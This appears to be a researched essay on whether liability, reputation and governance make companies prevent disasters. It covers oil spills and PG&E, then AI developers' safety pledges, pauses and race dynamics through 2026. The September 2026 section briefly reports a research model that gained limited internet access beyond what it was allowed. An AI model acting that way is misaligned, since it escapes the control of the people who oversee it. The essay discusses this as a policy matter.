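A company that faces heavier liability may hand the dangerous work to someone else instead of making it safer. Cancers caused by chemicals at work can take decades to appear, and by then a small contractor may no longer exist. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for this pattern in data on new small firms in the United States between 1967 and 1980. It linked the tougher liability of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries.

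Boomhower objects that the results of studies comparing industries or states may reflect other differences between them. The same objection applies to a 2002 study by Anna Alberini and David Austin, who compared toxic releases in states with strict liability and states with negligence rules. They found fewer accidents under strict liability, except among the smallest firms.

In a newer study, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked individual oil and gas wells and found that those earning little money often pass to companies with lower revenue. The new owners produce similar amounts from the wells but are less likely to plug them. One such company, Remnant, took over ageing oil fields in New Mexico in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. It left 401 wells across the state, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow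 Death*.

But contracting out dangerous work can increase a company's expected liability. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less of their shipping after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill led to heavier liability. A nearly insolvent contractor takes too little care, and the oil company may still have to pay for part of the damage. If a contractor is twice as likely to have a spill, and the oil company would pay 60 percent of the cost, the oil company's expected bill is 20 percent higher than if it had used its own ships. Companies therefore have a reason to pass danger to poorer partners only when the law lets them avoid most of the liability.

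### Tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act raised the basic federal limit on a large tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton. For a 100,000-ton ship, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. States could impose more liability, and most allowed unlimited liability for cleanup.

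The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports that American waters had no spill of more than a million gallons from 1991 through 1995, the longest such gap since records began in 1973. The previous two decades had 18 of these spills, or about one a year. At that rate, a five-year gap would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

It is much harder to say why the spills stopped. The act also required tankers to have double hulls, but the phase-out of older ships only began in 1995, so double hulls can't explain most of the early improvement. Other new safety rules and the shock of the *Exxon Valdez* spill might explain it. A committee of the National Academies thought it unlikely that anyone could give precise reasons.

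In the year after the act, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that shipowners worldwide were looking for ways to shield themselves from unlimited liability, and that industry officials thought some of these could make spills more likely. The record of the next few years suggests that safety improvements outweighed any such effect.

### BP could pay and PG&E couldn't

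The *Deepwater Horizon* was drilling a well for the oil company BP when it exploded in 2010, and the well spilled millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Federal law limited liability for property damage to $75 million plus cleanup costs. In *The Organizational Economics of the BP Oil Spill*, Klein (2010) thought this limit had weakened drillers' reasons to be careful. BP gave up that protection and, within two months of the explosion, promised $20 billion for claims. Its fund paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses in the first 18 months.

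Other claims took much longer. BP's $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states became final in 2016, and the payments will continue into the early 2030s. The disaster cost BP about $65 billion in total. The company sold oil fields, pipelines and refineries to help raise the money, but it never went bankrupt.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is California's largest utility. In November 2018, one of its ageing power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California makes utilities pay for property their equipment burns, even if the utility was careful. PG&E faced claims of about $30 billion from this and earlier fires, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

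PG&E promised $13.5 billion to a trust for the victims, half in cash and half in its own shares. When the company left bankruptcy in July 2020, the shares were worth about $4.3 billion instead of the promised $6.75 billion. The victims' compensation now depended partly on the share price of the company that had burned down their homes. According to the broadcaster KQED, the trust paid them only $7 million in 2020. The shares later recovered, but the trust could still pay only about 70 percent of each approved claim.

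Both companies had already paid heavily for a fatal accident. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and BP set aside $1.6 billion for compensation. Four years later, inspectors found hundreds of hazards there that the company had not fixed. A PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. The state's regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, and a jury convicted the company of crimes. PG&E was on probation when the Camp Fire started.

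BP seems to have improved after 2010. It set up a safety division with the power to intervene in its operations, and it reported 20 serious leaks and similar incidents in 2013, down from 74 in 2011. Some of that decline came from selling oil fields and refineries, including the one at Texas City.

PG&E changed too, but less successfully at first. In October 2019 it cut off power to more than two million people to avoid starting fires in high winds. This probably prevented some fires, but PG&E did not have to compensate most of the people who lost power. A federal judge calculated that the company had started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people, during its five years of probation. It later promised to bury 10,000 miles of power lines. A 2019 state law had also tied its executives' pay to safety, so the later changes were not due to liability alone.

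The companies' ability to pay made a large difference to the victims, but its effect on how the companies behaved is less clear. BP was rich enough to expect to pay for a disaster, and it still had one. But two disasters can't show what accidents liability prevented, so the studies of thousands of companies are better evidence.

### Reputation protects customers better than strangers

A company also loses money after an accident if customers and investors stop trusting it. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, measured how far American companies' share prices fell on news that they had broken environmental laws. The losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation accounted for almost none of them.

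*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, examines penalties for financial misconduct in Britain. Companies lost nearly nine times as much in reputation as they paid in fines when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but they had no detectable reputational loss when it hurt only third parties.

Trout argues that, for accidents in general, market pressure does more to prevent harm to customers than harm to strangers. This makes sense, because a customer whose bank cheated her will expect the bank to cheat her again, while a customer who buys petrol from a polluter still gets good petrol.

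Some customers punish a company for harming strangers. Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings found in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (2020) that BP's American petrol stations sold about 4 percent less fuel after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and earned 2.9 cents less per gallon. But prices fell less where BP had previously spent more advertising itself as green. An AI developer with a reputation for safety might likewise lose less after a disaster, whether or not it deserved that reputation.

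Reputation also depends on people finding out. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, examines internal documents from DuPont, a chemical company that released a toxic chemical for decades, at an eventual cost to the company of around $1 billion. The documents suggest that managers understood the danger and that polluting was still the profitable choice, given the chance of getting caught. Liability, regulation and reputation all failed because DuPont controlled most of the information. DuPont could have paid, so insolvency did not cause the failure.

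### What carries over to AI

AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued. Regulators and newspapers were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the changes. Liability and reputation should work best in cases like these, where the harm falls on a company's own users and the company can afford to pay for it.

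A company with Anthropic's June balance could pay in full for $65 billion of damage, as BP could, but not for $5 trillion, which would put it in the position of a small Texas driller. The Texas results suggest that making such a company put up more money would improve its conduct, but the bond would have to be enormous.

Texas also had thousands of producers, so it could lose several hundred without much effect on the oil supply. If a bond drove out one of the roughly five frontier developers, the other four would have more power over prices and politics. The smaller companies that adapt published models are more like the Texas drillers, and a bond could screen out the careless ones.

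Insurers in Texas could judge a driller by its finances and its record of spills and violations. No AI developer has a record of catastrophes, so insurers may be unable to tell a developer with dangerous habits from a safe one. Trout adds that founders of young, fast-growing companies tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence weakens the incentive liability creates, even for a company that can pay. The earlier developer with $130 billion would spend up to $1.3 billion to halve a 2 percent chance of disaster. If its founders believed the chance was only 0.02 percent, they would spend no more than $13 million to halve it.

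Liability is also slow. BP's largest settlement took six years. In that time, an AI developer might replace its models repeatedly, and the people who made the bad decision could sell their shares and leave.

Rivalry is probably the biggest difference. A driller that shuts a well for repairs can sell the same oil next year at the world price. A developer that delays a model by three months may lose customers to a competitor for good, so the same expected damages will make it less careful than the driller. Among chemical companies, Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came mainly from groups that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. A developer that is short of money and falling behind would have similar reasons to cut back on safety.

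### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could apply the Texas study's method to AI insurance. American insurers are withdrawing cover for generative AI, and businesses renew their policies at different times of the year. If businesses that have lost their cover give AI agents less freedom than similar businesses still waiting to renew, the prospect of paying claims themselves has changed their behaviour.

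That would be evidence about the users of AI. Frontier developers are harder to study because there are few of them and each usually releases the same model everywhere. If one state adopted strict liability, a developer might become more careful in all fifty, leaving researchers no unaffected state for comparison. Incident counts would also mislead researchers if liability discourages developers from looking for incidents, as Ramakrishnan fears. Kierans and colleagues argue that outsiders already struggle to check developers' safety claims because the companies are secretive.

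The best evidence would therefore come from inside the companies, through lawsuits or resident evaluators. It would need to cover both delayed releases and those that went ahead, and record what each precaution cost and how much the company expected to pay without it. Researchers could then see what happens when liability rises. If developers spend more on preventing $10 billion accidents but nothing extra on preventing $5 trillion ones, Shavell's limit applies to AI. If the same precautions prevent both, liability for accidents that companies can afford would also protect people from some accidents too large for the companies to pay for.

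## Do safety commitments hold when they are costly?

Liability gives companies little financial reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for, so prevention depends largely on what they do voluntarily. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. A company that delays a model it wasn't ready to sell gives up nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced decisions in which caution would have meant losing money or falling behind competitors. They have kept some promises and rewritten others before those promises applied.

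### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in charge, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. It advised investors to think of their money as a donation. On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman's dismissal put at risk a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their stock. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who came with him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

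OpenAI's board never said it had removed Sam Altman to stop a dangerous model, though people often describe the episode as a safety board losing to commercial interests. According to OpenAI's summary of an investigation it later hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct, the board acted because trust had broken down, not because it was worried about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether a board would block a risky release, but better evidence that a legal power to overrule management is weak when the staff can leave together and take the business with them.

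In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### What survived the restructuring

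Investors next put pressure on OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced a plan under which the nonprofit would give up control. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that ended nonprofit control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who cared about that promise. It still removed the cap on investors' returns, the promise that investors most wanted to remove.

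Elon Musk, who had put about $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, argued that the company had betrayed its founding purpose and asked a federal court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had made no binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI required enormous investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

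In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports time limits of three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in 2024 and said he had not understood the change until 2023, but the jury decided he should have known earlier. He plans to appeal.

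The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The verdict still matters to anyone who relies on a company's promise, because if the company changes gradually, its donors may never see an obvious moment to sue.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ten days later, it began training a new model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the best it had released, Nolan reported.

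The September pause was broader. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On September 28, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

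These decisions probably had some commercial cost, since OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and had filed preliminary papers for a share sale, which Altman said in September he had put off. But the company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the August pause that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

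A pause can also be good publicity. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suggested that the companies could gain public favour, influence over regulation and better share sales by warning about their own products. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the recent pause. Stopping for eleven days therefore had benefits for OpenAI as well as drawbacks, though that doesn't make the pause insincere.

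### How Anthropic rewrote its promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were, promised stronger safeguards at each level, and said it would hold a model back if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic faced an early test of its safety commitments in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei kept his promise, but doing so delayed the release by only a few days.

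Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in its original 2023 policy to define level 4, including the warning signs that a model was getting close to it, by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the new policy had capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up document linked from its page of past versions.

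The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts. TIME reported that under the new version, Anthropic would delay a model only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If Anthropic had fallen behind, it would not have to delay. Under the earlier version, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust could object to changes but not veto them.

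Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any model triggered it, so it never openly broke the promise. OpenAI's profit cap had likewise ended before it cost investors anything. Counting only broken promises would therefore make both companies look better than they should.

In the same month, Anthropic kept an expensive commitment of a different kind. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, although it had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but the designation could scare away other customers who work for the government. Anthropic went to court instead of giving in. But refusing a customer is easier in one respect than delaying a model, because it doesn't slow the company's research.

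### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Less than ten weeks later, on June 9, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public, according to NPR. The original Mythos remains restricted.

Waiting was a real sacrifice, since many companies would have paid for the model immediately. But management chose to wait, the trust agreed, and Anthropic thought it was ahead of its rivals. The February policy would have allowed Anthropic to wait even with every other promise removed. thezvi adds in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in several of the cases Amodei cites as costly choices, other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced the company to act as it did.

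### The delay of November 30

Anthropic's October prospectus gave investors little reason to expect the company to slow down if its rivals did not. According to thezvi, Anthropic told them it would lose to those rivals if it failed to use its models to build better ones.

Five weeks later, the company did slow down alone. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on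 its successors.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Anthropic has not said what the six-week delay will cost. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by a fifth, the delay would cost roughly $1.6 billion, a little over 1 percent of the cash and investments the company held in June. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed.

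Investors did not seem worried by Anthropic's six-week training delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With around 17 billion shares, that added about $250 billion to the company's value. Other news may explain the rise, but if investors accept a delay this calmly, stock market pressure is a weak excuse for refusing one.

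The table compares this delay with the earlier ones.

| Delay | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Almost a week | Sales of older models |
| Mythos, from April 2026 | Under ten weeks until a similar public model | Use by selected partners |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks | Other training, including the start of a stronger model |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Eleven days | Sales of existing models |
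| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Other research and development |

### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how much the November delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping the rest of its research.

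The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

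Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up half its lead while giving everyone else only a few extra days to prepare. The delay may also make the next model safer or harder to steal, which Lifland's estimate doesn't measure. But a company that slows down alone bears most of the burden by losing ground to its rivals, and the world gains little time.

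### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories also accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

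At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and more than 1,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories include people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift, also signed.

The changes of 2025 and 2026 show that the charge about weakened pledges is accurate. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data supports the charge about racing. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. In September, David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, yet "not concerned enough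 to delay the Anthropic IPO".

The signatories claimed that Anthropic is not safe, not that it is less safe than its rivals. The Center for AI Safety complains that people treat Anthropic as the most responsible developer and are therefore lenient with it. It adds that many safety researchers depend on money from Anthropic's leaders and hesitate to criticise them. That is a good reason to consider the statement, but it isn't evidence that the company is reckless.

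Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, made a similar attack, citing the abandoned promise to pause, compute deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices that included delaying Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and unusually strict filters on biology questions. The two lists are compatible, because Amodei's is mostly about how people may use Anthropic's models and Calvin's is mostly about how fast the company builds them.

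### The argument from rivalry

Amodei's main defence is that stopping alone would give the lead to someone worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also believes that a careful company in the lead can influence others to be more careful. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

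Axios describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but does better by racing, whatever the others do. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

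Whether the argument justifies continuing depends on a few quantities. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful company leads and *b* the higher chance if its rival does. Let *g* be how much continuing raises the careful company's chance of leading, and *s* the extra risk because its efforts make everyone go faster. Continuing lowers the total risk only if

*g(b – a) > s*

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent if the careful company leads and 10 percent if its rival does. If continuing raises the careful company's chance of leading from 20 to 50 percent, it removes 1.2 percentage points of risk (30 percent of 4 points). But if continuing also speeds up the race, and the faster race adds 2 points, the world would be safer if the careful company stopped, even though the rival would probably win.

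Nobody has measured these quantities, but some evidence suggests that the left side is smaller than Anthropic's defenders assume. Amodei himself writes that a company can influence its rivals without leading, though less powerfully. Chinese developers often copy American models by training on their outputs, so a slowdown by the American companies would probably slow them too, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. A slowdown by only one American company would affect them less, because they could copy the others.

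Every company can also make this argument about its competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said his company was pursuing self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. At most one company can be the most careful, and each company's leaders judge for themselves whether it is theirs.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It named a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but it has never stopped competing to help another project.

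Anthropic says that companies should slow down together. In June 2026 it said that a pause would work only if all the leading labs took part and could prove that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). OpenAI says it has since talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, and the November delay suggests that Giansiracusa was at least partly wrong.

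Amodei still makes one unconditional promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. Without a test they could apply themselves, outsiders can't tell whether he has kept that promise.

### Companies that foundations control

Denmark has a much longer record of companies controlled by charitable foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but 77 percent of the votes. Foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk.

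Researchers have mostly compared companies controlled by foundations with other companies in Denmark. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that listed companies controlled by foundations performed about as well as other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-controlled companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Christa Børsting and Thomsen used reputation surveys and employment records in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017), and found that these companies had better reputations, kept their employees longer and paid them somewhat more.

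These findings are correlations. A founder who gives his company to a charity may have run it differently from the start, and a company usually has to be successful before anyone sets up a foundation to own it. The studies measured stability, profit and treatment of staff, but none tested whether such a company gives up a profitable product because it might hurt strangers.

Novo Nordisk, a drug company controlled by a foundation, has a mixed record on safety commitments. In 2017 it paid about $58 million to settle American allegations that its sales staff had played down a possible cancer risk of its diabetes drug Victoza. In 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended it for two years over its promotion of a weight-loss drug. Foundation control did not prevent either episode, though other drug companies have done worse.

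The Novo Nordisk Foundation does use its power over the company. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation demanded a bigger change to the board than the directors wanted. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the board. The foundation has a charitable purpose, but it overruled the board to make the company more competitive.

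In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen scored Danish foundations on how separate their leadership was from that of the companies they owned, and found that companies with more separation were more profitable. They suggest that distance helps a foundation's board judge the company objectively. If the same holds for safety, the overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's company is a weakness. But the study measured profitability, which is a poor proxy for safety.

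### A decision that management would hate

The most informative event would be a board or trust blocking a profitable release that management openly wanted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly reported one. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, but they did so because they no longer trusted him, not to block a release, and he was soon reinstated. Management has made or supported every decision to delay a release since then.

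The absence of a public fight could mean that managers hold back dangerous models because they know the trustees would object, or that the trustees never object to anything that matters. To find out which is true, someone would have to record every delay that a company's safety staff requested, what it would have cost and what management decided. If management granted 18 of 20 requests but refused the only two that would have cost more than $1 billion, the 90 percent approval rate would be little evidence that the company accepts costly delays. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could collect such a record if the company gave them full access and let them publish it.

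Anthropic faces an easier test in January, when Amodei must decide whether to extend the delay. Both Mythos and the November delay came when the company had reason to think its models were the best available. If a rival overtakes it over the winter and Amodei extends the delay anyway, that would be much better evidence than either that its safety commitments hold. If he wanted to start training and the trust's directors persuaded a majority of the board to refuse, the founders would have to either accept the decision or use their votes to reverse it.
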